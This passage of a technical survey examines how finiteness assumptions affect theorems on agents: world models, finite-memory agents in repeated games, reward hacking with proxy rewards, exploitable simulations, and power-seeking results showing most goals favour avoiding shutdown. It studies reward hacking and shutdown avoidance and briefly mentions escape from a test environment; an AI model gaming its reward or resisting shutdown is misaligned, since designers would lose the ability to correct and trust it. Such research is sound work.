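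Others would weaken dominance so that it doesn't apply to infinite mixtures. Christiano became more sympathetic to this after writing the first two proofs, which is why the third doesn't assume dominance. He suggests a more drastic change for anyone committed to unbounded utility, which is to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty in decisions.

Physics may allow only finitely many outcomes, in which case the contradictions in the agent's preferences disappear. Those preferences may still not be sensible, because some of the outcomes can be so valuable that tiny chances of them determine every decision.

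The same issue affects predictions about populations of AI systems. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) examines expected utility when the fitness of AI programs converges to the highest level they can reach. If the average utility at each fitness level is bounded and varies continuously with fitness, expected utility converges to its value at that highest level. Without the bound, catastrophic programs can keep lowering expected utility even as their share of the population shrinks. For example, if their share at time t is 1/t and each does harm of size t², their contribution to expected utility is −t, which falls without limit.

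### Do general agents contain world models?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent's policy can work out approximately how the agent's environment behaves. They conclude that an agent must learn a model of the world to become good at a wide range of long tasks.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. The environment must also be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and acts deterministically. For every goal made up of at most n successive subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

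Suppose we want to know the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can take action a in state s 99 times and land in s′ at most r times, or do the same and land there more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of these. An optimal agent chooses the more likely one, so as we raise r, its choice switches near the median number of times a leads to s′. If it switches at r = 30, p is about 0.3.

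The error in the estimate is at most √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075. For p = 0.001, it is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so the agent may know very little about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy needn't reveal anything about the probabilities.

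The proof needs finiteness because the agent has to return to s after each attempt. In a finite communicating environment, some policy returns with probability one, by the same argument as for permanent risk, with "return to s" in place of "disaster". The number of times the agent lands in s′ therefore has a binomial distribution that depends only on p.

In an infinite environment, the agent may never get back to s. Suppose p = 0.5 and s′ leads straight back to s, but the other outcome puts the agent on the random walk from the previous section, where it returns with probability 0.618 whatever it does. Attempts that land in s′ are then overrepresented in the series the agent completes, making up about 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.618), or 61.8%, of the attempts. An optimal agent would switch near r = 61, and we would wrongly conclude that p is about 0.62. Other goals might still reveal the true value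 of p, so this example shows that the method of proof fails, but not necessarily that the conclusion is false.

The error bound is the same for finite environments of every size. One could extend the proof to a single infinite environment by assuming directly that the agent can always return to any state with probability one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise or see only part of the state, but still assumes a finite, communicating environment. Many finite environments aren't communicating, including the three-state robot example from the first section, where the robot can never leave the flat-battery state.

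## Agents with limited memory

An agent acting alone can do anything with a large memory that it can do with a small one. When several agents interact, a larger memory also gives each of them new ways to exploit the others, so agents that cooperate when their memories are small may stop cooperating when their memories grow.

A finite-state agent has a finite set of internal states, including a starting state. At each step it receives one observation from a finite list. Its current state and the observation determine its next state and its action, which also comes from a finite list. The internal states are states of the agent's memory, not of its environment, and b bits of memory provide 2ᵇ of them.

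*Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* proves that a finite-state agent can follow a rule if and only if the rule meets three conditions. The rule must give one action per observation, and each action must depend only on the observations so far. The possible histories must also fall into finitely many classes, where two histories belong to the same class if the rule gives the same actions after both, whatever the agent observes next. The agent then needs only one state per class.

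Suppose an agent reads a binary number one digit at a time and reports, after each digit, the remainder when the number so far is divided by k. Appending the digit b to a number x gives 2x + b. If the old remainder was r, the new one is the remainder of 2r + b, so the agent only has to remember r, which takes k states however long the number is. With k = 3 and the digits 1, 1, 0, 1, it reports 1, 0, 0, 1.

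Suppose an agent with n states reads a sequence of a's and b's and reports, after each letter, whether there have been more a's than b's. Among the histories that consist of 1, 2, …, n + 1 a's, two must leave it in the same state, one with i a's and the other with j, where i < j. After i further b's, the agent gives the same report in both cases, but the a's outnumber the b's only in the second, so one report is wrong. An agent with 1,000 states therefore makes a mistake on some sequence of at most 2,001 letters. For any fixed maximum length, some finite-state agent is always right, but no finite-state agent is right at every length.

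### Seeing only part of the state

In a partially observed MDP, the agent receives observations that give only partial information about the state of its environment. It can base its actions on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. An environment with only two states can produce infinitely many beliefs.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind a left or a right door, and the agent may listen as often as it likes before opening one. Each time, it hears a sound from the prize's door with probability 2/3 and from the other door with probability 1/3. Each sound from the left doubles the odds that the prize is there, and each sound from the right halves them. If the agent has heard d more sounds from the left than from the right, the odds are 2ᵈ to 1 that the prize is on the left. The agent's belief therefore depends on the difference between the two counts, which can grow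 without limit, so no finite-state agent can track it exactly.

The agent can still find the prize with probability 2ᵐ/(2ᵐ + 1) by opening a door as soon as one side leads by m sounds. For m = 10, the success rate is 99.9%, and 21 states are enough, one for each lead from −10 to 10.

Finding the best policy is harder when the agent cannot see the full state than in an ordinary MDP, but it is still possible with a fixed horizon. An agent with two actions, two observations and ten steps can face 1,023 different observation histories, so it has a finite number of deterministic policies, 2¹⁰²³. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the problem's size, and it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. An ordinary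 MDP, where the agent sees the full state, can be solved in polynomial time.

Without a fixed horizon, the problem can become undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can always tell whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability, even if the agent observes nothing and a plan is just a list of actions. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that although the environment has finitely many states, there are infinitely many probability distributions over them, and an algorithm may have to search infinitely many plans. The algorithm can calculate each finite plan's probability of success, so it will eventually find a good enough plan if one exists, but if none exists, the search may never end.

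Some questions about endless horizons remain decidable. If the agent discounts bounded rewards, planning far enough ahead gives the best achievable value to any desired precision, as in the previous section. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) shows that an algorithm can decide, in exponential time, whether an agent has any chance of avoiding a bad state forever. The answer depends only on which states are possible, not on their probabilities, and n states have only finitely many subsets. But no algorithm can decide whether an agent has any chance of visiting a goal infinitely often.

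*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) points out that considering only agents with finite memory doesn't avoid undecidability, because finite memory is already enough for reaching a goal. If a plan succeeds with probability above 1/2, its chance of succeeding within some finite number of steps is also above 1/2, and a finite-state agent can carry out the plan for that many steps.

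A fixed limit on memory helps because there are only finitely many deterministic agents with, for example, up to 100 states. Each one turns the environment into a finite Markov chain, and an algorithm can calculate the chance that the chain reaches the goal. A related problem is whether agents with a small memory can get arbitrarily close to certain success. As its title states, *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) classifies this problem as NP-complete, which means that solutions are easy to check but probably hard to find.

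Suppose the best agent with up to 100 states reaches the goal with probability 0.3. Then the best achievable probability is at least 0.3, but it could be 0.9. As the limit on states rises, the best result approaches the best that any agent could achieve, but no computable formula gives the number of states needed to get close. Such a formula would let an algorithm approximate the best achievable probability, which Madani, Hanks and Condon proved impossible. If the goal is something the designer wants to prevent, such as an escape from a test environment, the failure of every 100-state agent does not guarantee that larger ones will fail.

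### Counting to the last round

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. One version has these payoffs for each player:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the players know they will play ten rounds and see each other's choice after each one. In round 10, defecting earns a player one more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, and there is no later round in which the other could retaliate, so both defect. In round 9, both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Each player earns 10 in total, when both could have earned 30 by cooperating throughout. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states that every equilibrium of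 the game leads to defection in every round, for any known number of rounds.

If each player must use a finite-state agent with at most nine states, both players using tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, which takes only two states. The only way to score more than 30 against it is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for a total of 9 × 3 + 4 = 31. But the defector sees only cooperation until then, so it has to count the rounds itself, which takes ten states. With nine states, an agent that defects can score at most 29, for example by defecting in rounds 9 and 10. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on a 1994 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, gives the general result for n rounds, which holds when the limit is at least two states and fewer than n.

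| Limit on each player's states, in ten rounds | Can the players cooperate in equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| 1 | No, because an agent that can't react does best by always defecting |
| 2 to 9 | Yes, in every round |
| 10 to 1,022 | Not if both use tit-for-tat |
| 1,023 or more | No |

The last row starts at 1,023 because that is the total number of possible histories of the other player's moves before each of the ten rounds. An agent with a state for each history can follow any strategy, so the limit has no effect.

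In longer games, cooperation can survive even when both players have more than enough states to count the rounds. *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) showed that strictly self-interested players can cooperate if the complexity of their strategies has some limit, possibly a very large one. For example, if a game of N rounds is long enough and each player's limit is between N^(1/10) and N¹⁰ states, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff per round within 0.1 of the cooperative payoff.

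In such an equilibrium, the players use up their memory on something else. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes their opening moves as "a password to heaven". In Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's version, the players do the following:

1. Each plays a random sequence of d moves, called its business card.
2. They spend another d rounds evening out any difference in score.
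3. They cooperate for a while, then show that they remember both cards by playing back a combination of the two. They repeat this step until the game ends.
4. If either player departs from the plan, the other defects from then on.

There are 2ᵈ possible cards, and each requires different moves later, so remembering one takes at least 2ᵈ states. Twenty rounds can fill about a million states, which the players then can't use to locate the end of the game. Those rounds are a small part of a 10,000-round game. But if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, filling them takes a fixed share of the game. With enough states, the players can follow any strategy, so only defection remains.

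Neyman proves that cooperation is sustainable if one player's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, which means that the player's memory in bits is small compared with the number of rounds. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) reports a similar result that Lacote proved in 2005 for players that are computer programs. For these players, cooperation is sustainable if and only if the shortest program for one player's strategy is much shorter than the number of rounds.

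### When there is no last round

Backward induction needs a last round, so it doesn't apply if the game never ends. If the players care about their long-run average payoff per round, then by the folk theorem any feasible pair of averages that gives each player at least 1 is the outcome of some equilibrium. Both players can sustain cooperation with the two-state "grim" strategy, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for ever. Neither could gain by switching to another strategy, even one that needs unlimited memory.

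Whether the infinite game is a good model of a very long one depends on how much the players can remember. Players with unlimited memory can cooperate in the infinite game but defect in every finite one, however long. When memory is limited, long finite games do resemble the infinite game. Neyman lets both players' memory limits grow with the number of rounds, while the logarithm of the larger limit becomes negligible compared with both the smaller limit and the number of rounds. The possible equilibrium payoffs then converge to those of the infinite game.

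Making players prefer simpler strategies has a different effect from limiting their memory. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies players in the infinite game who want the highest average payoff and, among machines that achieve it, prefer the one with the fewest states. If both use the grim strategy, neither ever enters its punishing state, so each prefers to remove it. But a player without that state always cooperates, so the other can exploit it by defecting. If players may also change their machines during the game, Rubinstein proves that in the long run they either always defect or take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. Taking equal turns gives each an average of 2.

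Steady cooperation is possible again if the players choose their machines once, at the start. Both can defect in the first round, to show that they can punish, and cooperate from then on. This uses the punishing state, so a player that removes it averages at most 2.5 instead of 3. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, prove that all the outcomes in the folk theorem become possible again if using more memory lowers a player's payoff and players can randomise over machines.

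### Giving an agent more memory

A proof that a small agent can follow some rule, or reach a goal with some probability, also holds for a larger agent, because the larger agent can leave its extra states unused. But the larger agent may be able to do things that the small agent provably can't. It is harder to predict whether results about equilibria transfer, because extra memory also changes what the other players can gain by deviating. In the ten-round game, increasing the number of states from one to two makes cooperation possible, and increasing it from nine to ten lets each player exploit tit-for-tat.

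In games of pure conflict, a moderate advantage in memory makes little difference. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins otherwise. A player with n states can pick a random sequence of n moves and keep repeating it. Neyman's survey presents Elchanan Ben-Porath's proof that, when n is large, an opponent gains almost nothing in the long run unless its number of states is exponential in n. With somewhat more than 2ⁿ states, the opponent can learn to win nearly every round. A player with 1,000 states, or about 10 bits of memory, is therefore fairly safe until its opponent has roughly 1,000 bits.

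*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that if designers preserve cooperation by keeping agents' memories small or fully occupied, any noise will make that cooperation collapse. In the business-card scheme, for instance, one misread move can set off permanent defection.

Removing the known last round is more reliable, because then cooperation doesn't depend on anyone's memory being limited. The game need not be infinite; it can continue after each round with probability c. If two grim players meet, each expects a total payoff of 3/(1 − c), while a player that defects at once expects 4 + c/(1 − c). Cooperating is at least as good whenever c is 1/3 or more.

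## Reward hacking over finite and infinite sets of policies

If an agent has finitely many policies to choose from, its designer can almost always find an inexact version of the true reward function that never ranks two policies in the wrong order. No such version exists if the agent can vary its action probabilities freely.

Designers rarely know how to write down everything they want, so they reward something easier to specify, called a proxy. An agent trained on a boat-racing game, for example, learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Researchers call this reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues define when it is possible, for a given environment and a given set of policies:

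- Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.
- They are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order.
- A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same return.

Ties don't count as conflicts, so a trivial proxy is unhackable, but it gives the agent nothing to aim for. An equivalent proxy is unhackable too, but the designer has to get the whole ranking right to find one. The designer would like a safe inexact proxy, meaning one that is unhackable but neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward function.

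Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. The true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, but the proxy reward is 1 for each room.

| Rooms cleaned | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1.5 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2.5 | 2 |
| Attic and kitchen | 3 | 2 |
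| Bedroom and kitchen | 3.5 | 2 |
| All three | 4.5 | 3 |

The true return rises from each row of the table to the next and the proxy return never falls, so the pair is unhackable over these eight deterministic policies. A small change would make the pair hackable. If the kitchen were worth 3, cleaning it alone would be better than cleaning the attic and bedroom, but the proxy return would still be higher for the attic and bedroom, by 2 to 1.

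The same two reward functions become hackable if the robot can randomise. Suppose it always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom one time in five. Its true return is 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.3 and its proxy return is 1.2. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1, so the worse policy has the higher proxy return.

### Policies as points

The discounted visit count of a state and action is the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. A policy's return is the sum of reward times visit count over all states and actions.

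If the charging robot from the first section always recharges when Low, then with γ = 0.9 its visit counts are about 5.26 for working when Charged and 4.74 for recharging, so its return is 1 × 5.26 + 0 × 4.74 = 5.26. If it works when Low, the counts are 1 for working when Charged, 0.9 for working when Low and 8.1 for sitting Flat, so its return is 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.9 + 0 × 8.1 = 3.70.

Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and return is a linear function of those coordinates. For a given reward function, policies with the same return lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different returns are parallel.

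The cleaning robot's return depends only on the probability of cleaning each room, so its policies can be pictured as points in a cube. The deterministic policies are the eight corners, and the random policies fill the rest. Policies with equal true return lie on parallel planes through the cube. Policies with equal proxy return also lie on parallel planes, but these are tilted relative to the first set.

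### Why free randomising rules out inexact proxies

Suppose the robot cleans each room half the time, which puts it at the centre of the cube. If it cleans the attic 20 percentage points more often and the kitchen 15 points less often, its proxy return rises from 1.5 to 1.55 and its true return falls from 2.25 to 2.15. A change a thousand times smaller in the same direction also raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Every neighbourhood of the centre therefore contains a policy with a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the centre. A proxy avoids this only if its planes of equal return are parallel to the true ones, which requires its rewards to be proportional to the true rewards.

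Skalse and colleagues prove this for every environment with finitely many states and actions. Call a set of policies open if, for each policy in it, all sufficiently similar policies are also in it. The theorem is that on any policy set that contains an open set, two non-trivial reward functions are either hackable or equivalent. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Small changes to the action probabilities can move the visit counts in every direction that the environment allows. The visit counts of an open set of policies therefore contain a small ball.
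2. Through any point in the ball, draw the surface of equal true return and the surface of equal proxy return. If they are different surfaces, some nearby point is on the better side of one and the worse side of the other, which is a conflict. So if the pair is unhackable, the surfaces coincide.
3. Take any two policies in the whole set with equal true returns, and shrink the difference between their visit counts until a copy of the pair fits inside the ball. Because return is linear, the copies also have equal true returns. By step 2 they have equal proxy returns, and so do the original policies.

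The same argument works with the two reward functions swapped, so both functions have the same ties. Since they also never conflict, they rank everything in the same order.

The theorem can still apply when we exclude policies that no competent agent would use. The policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best contain an open set, and so do the policies that take some action at least 99% of the time in every state, so the theorem applies to both. It doesn't apply if the randomness is fixed in advance. A robot that follows a deterministic plan 99% of the time and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random still has only eight policies, and the proxy still ranks them without conflict.

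Skalse and colleagues leave infinite environments to future work, but a short argument covers many of them. Suppose the agent can also choose at random between whole policies before it starts, and all returns are finite. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its true return on the horizontal axis and its proxy return on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies gives every point on the line segment between them, so the plotted points form a convex region. If the region had any area, it would contain two policies, one with a higher true return and the other with a higher proxy return, and the pair of reward functions would be hackable. For an unhackable pair, the region must therefore be part of a straight line. If neither reward function is trivial, the line slopes upwards, and the two are equivalent. The argument doesn't depend on the number of states, so the impossibility result also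 holds when there are infinitely many.

### What finite sets allow

For finite policy sets, Skalse and colleagues prove the opposite result, that a safe inexact proxy exists for every true reward function. They start with a proxy identical to the true reward function and gradually change it into the exact negative, which reverses every strict ranking. A strict ranking must become a tie before it reverses, and there are finitely many pairs of policies, so there is a first moment at which some strict ranking becomes a tie. At that moment no ranking has reversed, so the proxy is unhackable, but the tie means that it isn't equivalent to the true reward function.

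With infinitely many policies, there may be no first moment at which a pair reverses order, because the true returns of two policies can be arbitrarily close, and such pairs may start to reverse immediately.

The proof also has to ensure that the proxy isn't trivial at the crucial moment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this step needs a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in one direction along the line, rank them in the other direction or tie them all. For example, suppose the robot can clean only the attic, and may do so never, half the time or always. Any proxy is then equivalent to the true reward function, opposite to it or trivial. If the visit counts aren't all on one line, the gradual change can avoid the trivial reward functions. The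 correction is minor, since most policy sets meet the condition.

The safe inexact proxy may not be the simplification a designer had in mind. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification if it keeps all the true reward's ties and turns some strict rankings into ties, as the cleaning proxy does. Some reward functions have no non-trivial simplification, even over a finite set of policies. In one of their examples, an environment with two states and two actions, any reward function that gives three of the four deterministic policies equal value must give the fourth the same value.

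Some infinite policy sets allow safe inexact proxies. Suppose the robot can either clean all three rooms or clean just one, choosing the bedroom with probability p and otherwise the kitchen. Each p gives a different policy, but the proxy assigns all of them a return of 1 and cleaning everything a return of 3, so it never conflicts with the true rewards. This set has no open subset, because the robot can vary its behaviour in only one direction. But other sets without an open subset rule out safe inexact proxies. One contains "kitchen only" and, for every p, "always the attic, and the bedroom with probability p". The true return of "kitchen only" is 2, which is within the others' range of 1 to 2.5, so an unhackable proxy must place it at exactly the same point among them.

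Every agent that runs on a computer stores its probabilities with finite precision, so its policy set is technically finite, but this gives little protection against reward hacking when the precision is high. Suppose the robot's probabilities must be multiples of 1/k. True returns are then multiples of 1/(2k), so a proxy that overvalues the kitchen by less than 1/(2k) can't reverse any strict ranking. This limit is 0.005 when k is 100 and 0.0000000005 when k is a billion. A safe inexact proxy exists for every k of 2 or more, but these proxies converge to the true reward function as k grows.

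Some finite sets used in practice are much coarser. Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that if developers improve a language model only by rewriting its prompt, a limit on the prompt's length leaves finitely many prompts. The theorem then guarantees that a safe inexact proxy exists if the visit counts aren't on one line, but the score the developers use need not be such a proxy.

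### Errors in a model of the world

A designer may have the right reward function but train the agent in a faulty simulation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward function. On any policy set that contains an open set, two transition models are exploitable unless they are equivalent or one is trivial.

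The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because return isn't linear in the transition probabilities. The new proof is based on the direction in which a small change of policy raises the return fastest. If this direction differs between the two models at some policy in the open set, some small change raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other. If the models have the same direction throughout the open set, they have the same direction everywhere, because return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the values of such a function in a small region determine it everywhere else. The two models are then equivalent. The proof also covers errors in the reward function.

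No such guarantee holds for finite policy sets. The paper's counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, another earns nothing, and the third earns a reward in only one of the two states. The first policy is best and the second is worst whatever the transition probabilities. All transition models are therefore equivalent, so none is both inexact and unexploitable.

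This counterexample poses no safety problem, because no error in the simulation could mislead the agent about these policies. More generally, if a finite set of policies has no ties, a sufficiently accurate simulation ranks them all correctly, since small errors in the transition probabilities change each return only slightly. The paper leaves open what general condition would show that a less accurate simulation is safe.

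It proves a weaker guarantee instead, which holds for every policy set, finite or infinite. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models' probabilities for where any action leads differ by at most δ. Call the models ε-exploitable if there are two policies such that each model prefers a different one, both by more than ε. This can't happen if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

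H = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)).

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11, so an agent with γ = 0.9, whose effective horizon is 10, is within the safe range. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the effective horizon is ten times longer, at 100, and the model has to be about a hundred times more accurate, with δ about 0.0001.

The proof starts from a known bound on how much a single policy's return can differ between the two models. The bound is h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), where h is the effective horizon. If one policy had the higher return in the first model and another had the higher return in the second, each by more than ε, then the return of at least one of them would have to differ between the models by more than ε. The formula for H gives the horizon at which the bound reaches ε.

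No better formula is possible in general. Suppose an agent earns 1 at each step until it falls into a pit, where it earns nothing. The left-hand path is actually safe and the right-hand path carries a 1% risk of falling at each step, but the simulation swaps them. With γ = 0.99, an agent that trusts the simulation expects a return of 100 and gets about 50. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states or policies, so it covers finite environments of every size. But for any fixed error, it eventually guarantees nothing as the horizon grows.

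### Is the definition too strict?

A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, even when the difference is tiny and no agent would ever use either policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call the requirement that no such pair exist "clearly too restrictive".

The cleaning robot example supports them. The robot's proxy is hackable once the robot can randomise, but cleaning every room gives both the highest proxy return and the highest true return. Any policy within 0.1 of the highest proxy return is within 0.2 of the highest true return. The theorem about near-optimal policies applies here, but the conflicts it guarantees are too small to matter.

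Skalse and colleagues agree that their definition is "arguably too strict". They consider every pair of policies because an agent may unpredictably get stuck at a poor policy or improve suddenly. But they think the definition's symmetry is a problem, because it counts complicated behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is very unlikely to find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by accident. Simple behaviour of this kind is more worrying, because it may appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy before further optimisation makes things worse. They suggest ignoring conflicts between the proxy and true reward below some size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked.

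In other respects the definition is too lenient. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised one of an automated judge's pass rates from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary the judge scored more highly, while the system's precision at finding defects didn't change. Most people would call that reward hacking, but the definition doesn't count it because the true measure didn't get worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a proxy can also do harm without giving a bad output the highest score. If the bad output's score is mediocre but still above the agent's current average, training can stall near that output.

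Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to an existing "base" policy, such as typical human driving. They require only that the proxy and true rewards be positively correlated over the situations this policy encounters, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy's. For instance, when people drive normally, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes. But an agent that controls some of the cars can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which leaves the cars there waiting indefinitely.

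They also prove a lower bound on the true return. Let r be the correlation, and measure improvements over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. Then

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visit counts are from the base policy's. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the square root is 0.3, so a proxy improvement of 0.4 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.125. The policies close to the base policy usually contain an open set, so the proxy remains hackable among them in the strict sense. The bound limits the damage by limiting how far the agent moves, and it makes no use of the number of policies.

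Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on this bound in five environments, most with large or infinite state spaces. The table shows the median true return over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
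| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In every case, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty did better. These figures are for the best penalty strength tried, but a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare an agent's performance with two values. The first is the value achieved with no agent. The second is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, which is roughly what would remain if the benefits of past human effort disappeared. In their grid example, these values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of those benefits. An agent that achieves 9 has done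 some good, even if its proxy is hackable and a better agent could have achieved more.

One can also keep the strict definition and shrink the policy set. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct a faulty proxy by asking people to compare the behaviour it produces with that of a reference policy. Under strong assumptions, including noiseless preferences, they prove that once the agent's policy stops changing, the repaired proxy is unhackable over just two policies, the agent's and the reference. This means only that the proxy doesn't rank the worse of the two higher. The guarantee doesn't extend to policies that further training might find. In the insulin simulation, when they optimised the repaired proxy for longer than they had during the repair, the true return eventually fell.

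## Claims about most goals or most environments

In a finite set, "most" means more than half of the members, which you can check by counting. In an infinite set, "most" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a probability measure (a rule that gives each part of the set a share of a total of 1), and different measures can give different answers.

Half of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are even. But if we pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, every whole number gets its own even partner and no even number is left over, so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. We can pair the whole numbers with the multiples of a million in the same way. Pairing therefore can't show that even numbers make up half of the total, or that multiples of a million are rare. We could instead find the share of even numbers among the first N entries in a list of the whole numbers and let N grow,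 but the result depends on the order of the list. The list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, … contains every whole number, and only a third of its entries are even. We also can't give every whole number the same probability, because the total would be either zero or infinite.

### Goals that favour staying switched on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that in many finite MDPs, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. They define "most" by counting permutations, the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states.

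Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on, and if it stays on, it can settle permanently in state A, B or C. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the four final states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18, so staying on is optimal in three quarters of the assignments.

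The proof swaps rewards instead of listing the permutations. If shutdown has the highest reward in an assignment, swapping that reward with A's produces an assignment that favours staying on. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues use one swap, which guarantees that at least half of the assignments favour staying on, counting ties. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses several. Swapping with A, B and C in turn gives three separate groups of assignments that favour staying on, each as large as the group that favours shutdown. With n such swaps, the share that favours staying on is at least n/(n + 1).

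Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the best return available from that state, averaged over some distribution of reward functions. The return is rescaled and excludes the reward for the state itself. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2. A state that offers a permanent choice between two states has power 2/3, and one that offers a permanent choice among three has power 3/4.

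Seeking power in this sense isn't always optimal. Suppose one road leads directly to a fork between two permanent homes, and another leads to the same fork but first passes an inn where the agent could also stay forever. The inn has power 3/4 and the fork 2/3. But for an agent that discounts the future only very slightly, the road past the inn is best only if the inn has a higher reward than both homes, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise, the direct road gets the agent to the better home sooner.

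The theorem uses finiteness in two places. First, a finite MDP has an optimal policy for every reward function, but an infinite MDP may not. Second, a reward function on finitely many states has finitely many permutations, so one can count them. If the agent could settle in any of infinitely many states, with all rewards different and one of them highest, infinitely many permutations would favour shutdown and infinitely many would favour staying on. The two groups can be paired off exactly, like the even numbers and the whole numbers, so counting would not show that either is larger.

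The conclusion that most goals favor avoiding shutdown can still hold for infinitely many states if a probability measure defines "most". If an agent that stays on can reach n states, and all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best with probability 1/(n + 1). With infinitely many states, some other state has a higher reward than shutdown with probability one, although no state is best. But if the agent's goal is instead to reach one particular state out of infinitely many, no probability distribution makes all such goals equally likely, and shutdown could be the most likely goal.

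Turner and Tadepalli also drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They treat decision-making as a function from a parameter, such as a reward function, to a choice. The function is retargetable if some permutation of the parameter turns every choice from the smaller set into a choice from the larger one. Agents that minimise utility are retargetable, and so are agents that pick at random among all options that are good enough. An agent that shuts down regardless of its parameter is not retargetable.

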